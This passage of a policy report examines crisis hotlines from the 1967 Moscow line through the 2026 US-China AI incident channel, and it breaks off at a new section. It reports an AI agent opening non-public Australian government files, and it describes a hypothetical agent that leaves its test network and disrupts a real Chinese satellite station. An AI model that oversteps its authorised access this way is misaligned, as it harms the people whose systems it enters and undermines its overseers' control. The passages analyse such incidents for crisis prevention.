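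The line's first major test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* by mistake, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers could have thought the planes were going to attack Egypt. This is probably the clearest example of a hotline supporting deterrence by predictability, because the message explained a military movement that a rival could see but might easily misread.

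Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting in Syria within hours. Johnson ordered the US 6th Fleet to move closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline made the crisis worse.

*Call Me Maybe* classifies 85.7% of the messages from that war as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. Those percentages correspond to 18, one and two messages out of 21. A single threat to enter the war can matter more than 18 crisis-management messages, so the count may make the line look more calming than it was. Such a threat can also be useful. Kosygin told Johnson roughly where the Soviet threshold lay, which Johnson might otherwise have learned in a worse way.

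In the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But he sent his most dangerous message through the Soviet ambassador, who telephoned Henry Kissinger on the evening of 24 October and read him a letter warning that Moscow might intervene alone. That night, Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world without first using the hotline to explain why.

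Governments have also used the line to apply pressure. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Kissinger and an aide drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, according to Kissinger's account, which Miller cites. President Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message in office by hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Most problems are too minor for a hotline between leaders. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange information below the level of heads of state. The American centre is in the State Department and its counterpart is in the defence ministry in Moscow. The link between them opened on 1 April 1988. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* reports that the American centre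 went on to handle messages for 13 arms control and security agreements.

Most of this traffic is routine, so staff can practise the procedures on messages that don't matter much and learn what a normal one looks like. They also notice quickly when the line fails. Regular contact also makes an urgent question less alarming, because a message from an office that writes every day does not in itself suggest that war is close. In 2013, the two countries agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents, where a government might need to ask whether an intrusion was official before deciding how to respond.

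Message traffic between the centres depends on the agreements that call for it. In 2023, Russia stopped most of its exchanges under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. A centre can remain open after that, but its staff have less reason to contact their counterparts.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China agreed on a presidential line in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing in a crisis, by these lines or other means.

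| Event | What the Americans tried | How China responded |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called President Jiang | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry took 12 hours to answer |
| Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone, 2016 | The Americans radioed the Chinese ship to ask for it back | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
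| Chinese fear of an American attack before the 2020 election | General Mark Milley used the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | The defence secretary and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| American shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | The defence secretary tried the defence link | China refused the call |

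These crises became well known, often because communication failed, so one success in six attempts doesn't show how often the lines are answered in general. Still, the failures include almost exactly the situations the lines were for. The 2016 case is especially relevant to uncrewed craft, because the two ships could talk to each other and China still kept the drone for days.

On 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing also cancelled three sets of regular military talks with the United States, including the meetings on safety at sea. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023, 15 months later. The separate US-China channels of 2026 could be suspended in the same way.

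North Korea has repeatedly abandoned its lines to the South. It stopped answering in 2016 and again in 2020, restored contact in 2021, and stopped again in April 2023. South Korean officials had been calling at fixed times each day, so they noticed at once. Between 2013 and 2018, North Korea also refused to answer the American-led United Nations Command, whose officers sometimes read messages across the border through a megaphone instead. The other side can learn something from a refusal, but it may not be able to tell whether the reason is anger over an exercise or preparations for something worse.

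### The call that ended the fighting in May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline for routine use between their directors general of military operations. These officers can pass on orders to stop firing, and they need no translators because both speak English. Nukta reports that in February 2021 the two directors issued a joint statement recommitting to the 2003 ceasefire, and firing across the Line of Control in Kashmir fell sharply.

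In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days after an attack on civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) puts the death toll at around 70 and notes that the two countries had not launched missiles so deep into each other's territory since becoming nuclear powers. IANS's *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India* quotes Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, as saying that he spoke to his Pakistani counterpart at 15:35 Indian time on 10 May. They agreed to stop firing at 17:00, 85 minutes later.

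Ghai said he had already tried to explain India's opening strikes to his counterpart on 7 May, and that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down. The time from contact to ceasefire was therefore either 85 minutes or more than three days, depending on whether that attempt counts. The equipment was the same on both days, but by the second both governments were ready to stop.

It is disputed how much the United States did to make the two governments ready to stop fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) notes that their accounts of its origin differed. India's foreign secretary, quoted by DW, denied any American mediation and said the militaries had arranged the ceasefire directly at Pakistan's request. Both versions could be partly true. American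 officials may have helped persuade Islamabad or New Delhi to stop, while the hotline gave the two armies a fast way to agree on a time.

The line was also useful after the ceasefire began. Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire on the first night, and on 11 May India sent a hotline message threatening a response if it happened again, as The Fiji Times' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* (2025) reports. The next day's call started about five hours late because Pakistan wanted to discuss matters beyond the military's remit, according to The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025). Aaj News' *Pakistan, India DGMOs establish first hotline contact* (2025) reports that it lasted about 45 minutes and that the directors agreed to keep up their weekly contact.

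The same two countries had an easier opportunity to use their hotline in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and could have quickly explained the mistake. Pakistan prepared to retaliate, but *Call Me Maybe* cites a report that nobody activated the hotline.

### Why a government might stay silent

Chinese officials and analysts often argue that hotlines encourage the risky behaviour that makes them necessary. On this view, American ships and aircraft would patrol closer to China if their commanders thought they could resolve incidents by talking. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to people who speed. According to Breaking Defense, Rear Admiral Mike Studeman told a Washington audience that Beijing sees the hotline as an American "safety net" and hopes that removing it will make American forces more cautious.

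The objection has some logic. Suppose there are ten close encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a serious fight, and a reliable hotline halves that chance. If the United States then increased the encounters to 15, the expected number of fights would still fall, from 0.1 a year to 0.075. The hotline would make fighting more likely only if encounters rose above 20. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves, so it might prefer ten dangerous encounters to 15 safer ones. There is little sign that the lack of communication has reduced encounters, since American warships kept sailing through the Taiwan Strait during the freeze of 2022 and 2023. They might have sailed more often with a working hotline, but there is no way to check.

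Chinese officers may also lack the authority to answer. Fortune (2023) describes a system in which political leaders consult slowly before anyone speaks, so rival generals cannot talk on their own initiative. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. This explains a delay of 12 hours, or perhaps several days, much better than it explains a 15-month freeze.

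Silence can also be a bargaining move. Michael Green, a former American official, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Beijing wants Washington to be "anxious and nervous". In the same article, the political scientist Victor Cha suggests that Chinese officers mainly want to avoid blame. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because the call goes unanswered whether an officer is waiting for instructions or has orders to keep the Americans guessing.

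The cases where China does communicate suggest why it is silent in others. In 2020, Beijing feared an attack and wanted to know what Washington intended, so answering served its interests. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* also reports that China has agreed to a hotline between Vietnam's navy and the Chinese command responsible for the South China Sea. China probably would not have agreed to this if its system could never delegate authority. Slow authorization seems to explain the first hours of silence, but the longer refusals seem to be a political choice.

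The remedies therefore differ. Freeman and McFarland recommend a text line, proposed by the researcher Christian Ruhl, on which a junior officer could confirm receipt without giving an official reply. This would help when the officer lacks the authority to reply, because the sender would at least know that the message had arrived. It would not help when a government wants the sender to worry. For that, they suggest low-profile talks between designated officials and unofficial meetings of retired commanders, which are less obvious targets for suspension. The Pentagon learned of Chinese fears through such meetings before Milley's call in 2020.

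Relying on a hotline that may go unanswered carries its own risk. The Washington Times (2020) quotes James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, who feared that China might make the United States dependent on a hotline and then ignore it in a crisis. Pacific Forum (2022) carries a similar warning that another hotline would give "false hope". A commander who plans to ask before shooting could lose several minutes waiting for an answer and then treat the silence as evidence of an attack.

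### Do hotlines change outcomes?

The evidence that hotlines help in crises is weak. Weinberger, the American defence secretary, said in 1983 that the Washington-Moscow link had been "invaluable in major crises", but no government has published a complete list of its uses. Officials choose which messages to declassify, and they may prefer those that reflect well on them. Comparing pairs of states with and without hotlines would not show whether the lines help either, because states on better terms are more likely both to install one and to resolve their next crisis peacefully.

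Comparing crises in which leaders used a hotline with those in which they didn't can understate its benefit, because leaders tend to use it when things are going badly. Suppose there are 100 mild crises, of which 10% would escalate without a hotline, and 100 severe ones, of which 50% would, and that using the hotline halves the risk in both. If leaders use it in 20 of the mild crises and 80 of the severe ones, 21 of those 100 crises escalate. Only 18 of the 100 crises in which they don't use it escalate, so the hotline appears harmful even though it halved the risk each time it was used.

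Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, argue that the hotline helps because using it lets leaders trust each other temporarily. This could explain why leaders used it when quicker channels were available. *Call Me Maybe* objects that Simon and Simon offer little evidence for the underlying theory and seem to have chosen cases in which the leaders cooperated. A fairer test would have to include cases such as the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war and about which no hotline message is known.

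*Call Me Maybe* proposes a wargame in which researchers randomly give some teams a working hotline and take it away from others. The research for the paper, published in January 2023, found no game that had done this. Random assignment would solve the selection problem, but the stakes would still be low.

The possible benefits are large enough that they can justify acting on weak evidence. *Call Me Maybe* compares a limited nuclear war that kills 1 million people with an all-out one that kills 1 billion. If there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and a hardened hotline cuts the chance of escalation to all-out war from 20% to 19.98%, it saves about 2,000 lives a year on average. But every number in that estimate is an assumption, and so is the direction of the effect. If the line carried a misleading message that raised the chance to 20.02%, it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths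 a year on average.

### Talking at machine pace

A hotline is far too slow to interrupt the drone battle described earlier, in which ten replies took 20 seconds. Suppose a government needs five minutes to write a message, which then takes one minute to deliver and four to translate. If the other side needs ten minutes to agree on and write a reply, and delivery and translation take another five, the exchange lasts 25 minutes. Instant delivery and translation would cut that to 15 minutes, about the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

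Leaders could still use the line to stop the next battle. If both sides' drones had orders to pause after the first losses, an explanation might arrive before they resumed fighting. The governments could save a few more minutes by agreeing on standard messages in advance. A duty officer would fill in the time, place and craft involved and say whether other forces were holding fire. The officer would need permission to send the message without waiting for a president's approval.

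Machines could send such notices themselves, but a hacked or faulty system could then report a malfunction that had not happened or announce a pause that nobody had ordered. Faster messages might also distract leaders from information that arrives more slowly. Miller cites research by Simon and Simon, which found that in 1967 leaders occupied with the hotline missed information from a diplomatic meeting because it reached them through slower channels.

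### CATALINK and the problem of survival

The line might be most valuable for limiting or ending a nuclear war, but that is also when it is least likely to work. In 1983, a Harvard group warned that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the Australian scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Its terminals are in or near capitals that an enemy might destroy, and its satellites and networks are also vulnerable. Both assessments are old, and governments keep current specifications secret.

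Existing lines also leave gaps. There are nearly a dozen, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine*, but some nuclear-armed states have no link between their leaders, and the systems do not work with each other. Linking every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 lines. Even then, in a crisis where one state's mistake could alarm several others, its leader would have to repeat the same explanation eight times to reach all the other leaders.

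The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has designed a shared alternative called CATALINK. Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes three parts:

- The Puck is a simple device on which a leader writes and reads text messages.
- The Broker chooses a route for each message.
- The ROCCS is a permanently active mesh network, in which many stations relay messages over several radio frequencies, so that a message can go round a station that has failed.

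Anyone can read the prototype's code, and each state would build its own device with parts from suppliers it trusts. The code is short enough for specialists to understand every line, and the designers want to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a messaging device can be open to inspection, because little about it needs to stay secret except its encryption keys and the messages.

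The Puck's creators intend it to supplement existing hotlines, according to an early description (Nautilus Institute, 2020). It would deliver a text in minutes, which could be fast enough to help end a war but too slow to stop a fight between machines. A government such as China's could still ignore a Puck message as easily as a telephone call, though an automatic receipt would at least rule out a broken line.

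CATALINK has also made more progress as an idea than as a diplomatic project. Switzerland and Germany support the work, but it needs most, and ideally all, of the nuclear-armed states, and the search for government backers was still under way in April 2026. *Call Me Maybe* counts three publicly known upgrades to the Washington-Moscow line in its first 59 years, or about a 5% chance in any given year. Those upgrades required agreement between only two governments, which already had a line.

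The safety-net objection also applies, with much higher stakes, to a line that would certainly survive. Leaders might hesitate to begin a limited nuclear war if they doubted that they could negotiate an end to it, so better communications could make starting one seem safer. *Call Me Maybe* leaves open whether this deterrent effect exists. The possibility seems a poor reason to keep the line fragile, because a nuclear war could begin by accident even if leaders were cautious, and they would then need to talk.

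Even if a network survived, someone at the other end would need the authority to stop the war. The opening strikes of the 2026 war killed Iran's leader. If a strike killed the leader of a nuclear-armed state, the Puck might pass to a deputy whom the other side had never dealt with. A valid encryption key would show that a message came from the right device, but not that the missile crews would obey the sender.

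## The US-China incident channels set up in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about incidents involving AI. Either government could use it to explain an AI system's actions before the other treated them as an attack, much as President Johnson explained the American planes near the *Liberty* in 1967. By late November, the two governments had said very little publicly about how the channel would work. Their militaries' separate talks about crises began earlier and take place more regularly.

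### What each government announced

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that this channel did not continue under the next American president. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI.

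*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) traces the incident channel to a September meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced the result. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), lists the same two items but calls them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

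The difference in names could lead the two countries to disagree about which incidents to report. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who took the term literally might not report a fault in an ordinary patrol drone, while a Chinese official would expect to hear about any AI incident.

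Trump also set limits on what the United States would share. After the summit he said that the country was far ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days later he was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). These limits affect the channel because a useful report about an AI accident often reveals some of what the AI can do.

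### Separate talks between the militaries

China's foreign ministry also announced that the September summit had produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between the two militaries. CBS News describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The White House fact sheet does not mention the memorandum, and it was still unclear in late November whether the two sides had signed it.

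The defence ministries' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group predates the September agreement. It held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officials discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation. Officers from both militaries also met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well their forces had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

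Some incidents clearly belong to one set of talks. The militaries should handle it if a navy loses control of an armed drone near a foreign ship, and the AI channel should handle it if a company's software breaks into a foreign hospital's network. Software that breaks into a military satellite network could fall under either. Beijing might then hear from the Treasury that the intrusion was an accident while the Pentagon said nothing. Sending every urgent AI message to both the civilian and military contacts, with the same reference number, would help avoid this.

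### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Trump called them "joint guardrails". He didn't say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

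Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Chinese readout also promised an action plan on "strategic stability". None of this is an agreed list of guardrails, and "minimum" may be a journalist's word.

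Bessent was more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said, more narrowly, that no *major* military operation should start without a person being involved. The first version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire a drone's weapons. The second would allow a general to approve an operation and then leave the software to choose targets for days.

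VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

The arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as telling Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge. They expected to meet again in Miami in December. But Washington had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. Beijing could suspend the AI channel in such a dispute.

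### Confidence-building rather than arms control

Lonergan judges the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. This is a much easier standard to meet, since an incident channel could be worth having even if both sides used it only when it suited them, while an arms control treaty might fail if one side secretly broke it.

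The channels will suit the two governments best when the victim has already noticed the incident. If Chinese investigators trace a break-in to American servers, Washington gains little by staying silent, and Beijing can see that no explanation has arrived.

A government has less reason to report an incident the other side hasn't noticed. Suppose admitting to one does the government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the admission reveals, while having the other side discover it without an explanation does 20. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. Software that is good at hiding might keep the chance well below that, so a voluntary channel will probably miss many of the most skilful intrusions. The other side can't overreact to an intrusion it hasn't noticed, but it may discover the intrusion months later, during a crisis.

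### Triggers, contacts and deadlines

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement left open which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Shortly before the summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had published proposals that would help with both questions. They belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official talks, but that neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

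Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy. The loose wording of Bessent's claims suggests this is a real problem. Jiang also proposes a military hotline on which a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

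The list of protected systems could also determine which incidents are urgent. Each government would report at once if an AI system under its jurisdiction entered one of them without permission. The list should be narrow, because duty officers would soon stop reading the messages if there were too many. If AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, made 10,000 unauthorised logins a year across the two countries, reporting each one would mean 27 messages a day. If one login in 1,000 reached a protected system, only ten a year would need an urgent message. The governments could put the rest in a monthly summary, which would also keep the line in regular use.

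Sisson's rule would also make it less attractive for a government to blame its software for such an attack. If the government had promised that only humans would start these attacks, blaming the software would mean admitting that it had failed to keep the promise.

It is also unclear who would answer a message. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, but Asia Society reports that the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in Geneva. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI, and Bessent's Treasury Department led the work on the new channel. A channel needs one office on each side that is staffed at night and will still exist after an election. The State Department envoy who helped lead the Geneva talks held a post that disappeared when the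 administration changed.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing talks modelled on the US-China military maritime talks, because the two countries have sustained talks that were regular, narrow in subject and useful to both. Regular meetings would also give officials a chance to agree on deadlines, which the September announcements do not mention.

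### The company that knows first

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files of the Australian government, which learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. A US promise to notify Australia within 24 hours of learning about such an incident might not have shortened that delay, because the 24 hours would have started only when OpenAI told the US government.

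As an American ally, Australia had little reason to see the intrusion as the start of an attack. If the files had been Chinese, investigators would have had almost three months to find the intrusion themselves and would probably have called it espionage. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

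Companies in the United States and China already have to report some incidents at home, but neither country's rules were written for an agent that causes trouble abroad. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. The law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that only read foreign files might not qualify. China's cyber regulator gives network operators as little as one hour to report serious incidents, but its rules mainly cover damage to networks in China.

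Nuclear power offers a better model. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have joined. It requires a government to notify affected states "forthwith" of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, including one at a private company under its jurisdiction. It also lists what the notice should contain and requires contact points that are always available, but reporting nuclear weapon accidents remains voluntary.

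A similar agreement for AI would have to make each government responsible for its companies. A company would telephone its own government as soon as it learned that its agent might have entered a protected system, and the government would have a separate deadline for telling the other country. Some companies would still miss incidents or argue about whether they qualified, because a break-in by software is much harder to recognise than a large radiation leak.

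### A break-in at a satellite station

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a conflict. In one hypothetical scenario, an American company tells an AI agent to attack a copy of a satellite ground station on a closed test network. An engineer has mistakenly left the network connected to the internet, and the agent finds a real Chinese station that uses the same software. Nobody at the company knows that the station, which handles weather satellites, also relays data from satellites that watch for missile launches. It is 2 a.m. in Beijing and 2 p.m. in Washington.

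| Minute | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent logs in to the real station | Nobody notices |
| 6 | The agent restarts a server to test a weakness | The station loses its satellites, and the missile-warning centre loses some of its data |
| 12 | The company still thinks the test is going well | Engineers trace the login to an American cloud service |
| 15 | An alarm shows traffic leaving the test network | Officers check radars and other satellites for signs of an attack |
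| 17 | An engineer switches off the agent's servers | The suspicious traffic stops |
| 27 | The company calls the government's duty officer | Commanders discuss whether to raise the alert level |
| 35 | The duty officer sends a first message | Commanders are still discussing the alert |
| 36 | The duty officer receives an automatic receipt | The Chinese duty officer reads the message |
| 60 | The duty officer sends the promised update | Engineers compare it with their own records |

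From minute 12 to minute 36, Chinese commanders know that the intrusion came through American servers but have no explanation for it. Some missiles fired from a nearby submarine would arrive in less than those 24 minutes. If the company called at minute 18 and the duty officer filled in a prepared form in three minutes, the message would go out at minute 21 and the gap would shrink to about ten minutes. Even a perfect line between the governments would make no difference if the company spent a day consulting its lawyers before calling.

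The first message should be short and contain only what the sender knows.

| Item | What the American message would contain |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The agent belongs to a named American company. The duty officer knows of no government agency that ordered its actions. |
| Intent | The company meant the agent to attack a copy of a ground station on a closed network. |
| Whether it has stopped | The company switched off the agent's servers at 02:17 Beijing time. It is still looking for programs the agent may have left behind. |
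| Evidence | The message lists the internet addresses and the account that the agent used. |
| Next update | The duty officer will write again at 03:00 Beijing time, even without any news. |

The third item is the easiest to get wrong. If the message claimed the attack was over, and a program the agent had left behind then restarted another server at minute 45, Beijing would think Washington had lied. Describing what the company has done is safer. Stating the time of the next update gives Chinese commanders a reason to wait until 03:00, and if the American officer sends it on time, they have a small reason to trust the rest of the message.

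Any apology can come later, because a duty officer who had to settle its terms first would not send anything by minute 35. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China held the plane's crew for 11 days while the two governments argued over how far the United States should apologize.

### Why Beijing might not believe it

A caught spy would send much the same message. Beijing has also rejected American explanations before, including Washington's claim that outdated maps led it to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three Chinese journalists. In the hypothetical case, the agent has interrupted missile-warning data, which an attacker would want to do. The company may also sell software to the Pentagon. Even if the duty officer is honest, an intelligence agency could have used the company's test as cover without the officer's knowledge.

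Washington would have similar doubts about a message from Beijing. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials would find it hard to believe that a Chinese company had acted alone.

Evidence that a spy would not want to give away would be more convincing than a bare claim. For example, the Americans could list every password the agent stole and every hidden way back into the network, so that Chinese engineers could block them. This would defeat the purpose of a spying operation but would not hurt a company that never wanted the access.

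A careful spy might leave one way in off the list, but Chinese engineers might find it later, which would be strong evidence that the original explanation was false. The list should therefore come in an update, once the company has had time to complete it, and the sender should be free to add to it. American officials may also resist sending it at all, because Beijing would learn from it how the agent works, and Trump said he did not want that sort of openness.

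### Making a false excuse expensive

No court is likely to punish a great power for falsely claiming that a deliberate act was an accident, so the two governments would have to agree on a penalty in advance. That penalty has to be larger than the one for the act itself. Suppose that a deliberate intrusion would bring retaliation that does 10 units of harm, and that a false excuse has a 25% chance of exposure. If exposure brings only the same retaliation, lying cuts the intruder's expected harm from 10 to 2.5. The penalty after exposure would have to reach 40 to remove the advantage of lying. If better records, such as the sealed logs described earlier, raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a penalty of 20 would be enough. Such records could therefore do more good than harsher threats, which carry their own risk of escalation.

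One possible penalty for a proven lie is to withdraw the benefit of the doubt. For two years, say, the other government would treat any similar incident as deliberate unless it received independent evidence of an accident. This penalty would be easy to impose and the threat of it easy to believe, but it would be dangerous if a real accident followed. Closing the channel would be worse, since both sides would lose a way to explain the next incident.

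The owner could also pay for the damage whether or not it was at fault, so calling an incident an accident would not reduce the amount owed. Space law already has such a rule for damage on the ground. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. For AI incidents, the owner would pay for the harm, plus a penalty if it had lied about the cause.

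Heavy penalties can also discourage honest governments from reporting accidents. Suppose investigators wrongly judge 5% of true accident reports to be lies. A penalty of 40 then adds 2 to the expected loss from every honest report, which doubles the loss from admitting an unnoticed incident from 2 to 4. A government would now report such an incident only if the chance of discovery were above 20%, instead of 10%. The penalty should therefore apply only when there is strong evidence of a deliberate lie. A government that corrects its own mistake before the other side discovers it should face no extra penalty. Otherwise, its duty officers would wait until they were certain of every fact, and the first message would arrive too late to calm the other side.

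## Shared early warning and advance notification

Governments can reduce the time pressure on duty officers by explaining an event before it happens. This is advance notification, as when Russia announces that it will test a missile the next day. With shared early warning, rivals exchange what their sensors detect, so an officer who sees an apparent launch can check whether the other side detected it too. Notification works only for events that the sender has planned or at least understands. Shared warning can also help with a third country's missile or a false alarm caused by sunlight, but only if the rival is willing to share its sensor data.

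### Launch notices since 1971

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces mandatory launch notices to the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. The table shows how the main agreements differ.

| Agreement | Members | What they announce | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States and Russia | Missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction | In advance, with no set period |
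| Launch-notification agreement, 1988 | United States and Russia | All launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 states | Ballistic missile and space launches | No set deadline |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | India and Pakistan | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least three days |

The 1971 agreement also requires each side to notify the other at once if an accident might set off a nuclear weapon, if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something interferes with that system. These duties are harder to enforce than the duty to give notice of launches, because each government judges for itself whether an alarm was serious enough to report. Five days after the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, it was the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who sent President Carter a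 worried message about it.

The 1971 rule left out many tests because a Soviet missile could fly from European Russia to Kamchatka without leaving Soviet territory. The 1988 agreement covered those tests too. The launching side gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land, and the notice stays valid for four days. An officer can then check a real launch against the notice. A single missile that rises from the announced place in the announced direction is almost certainly the test, but the officer could not assume that about five missiles. An attacker could pass off very little of an attack as the announced test, and sending a notice would give the victim a day to watch that launch site closely.

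Ordinary safety notices to aircraft and ships are less useful for this purpose because they give the area and hours to avoid but don't have to identify the hazard as a missile.

The India-Pakistan agreement also requires both countries to keep test launches at least 40 kilometres from their border and planned impact areas at least 75 kilometres away. It covers only ballistic missiles, so India would not have had to announce even a planned test of the cruise missile that it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The Hague Code is broader but looser. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes that the code does not firmly define the rockets that members should announce. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan remain outside it, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour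 Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

### What ended with New START

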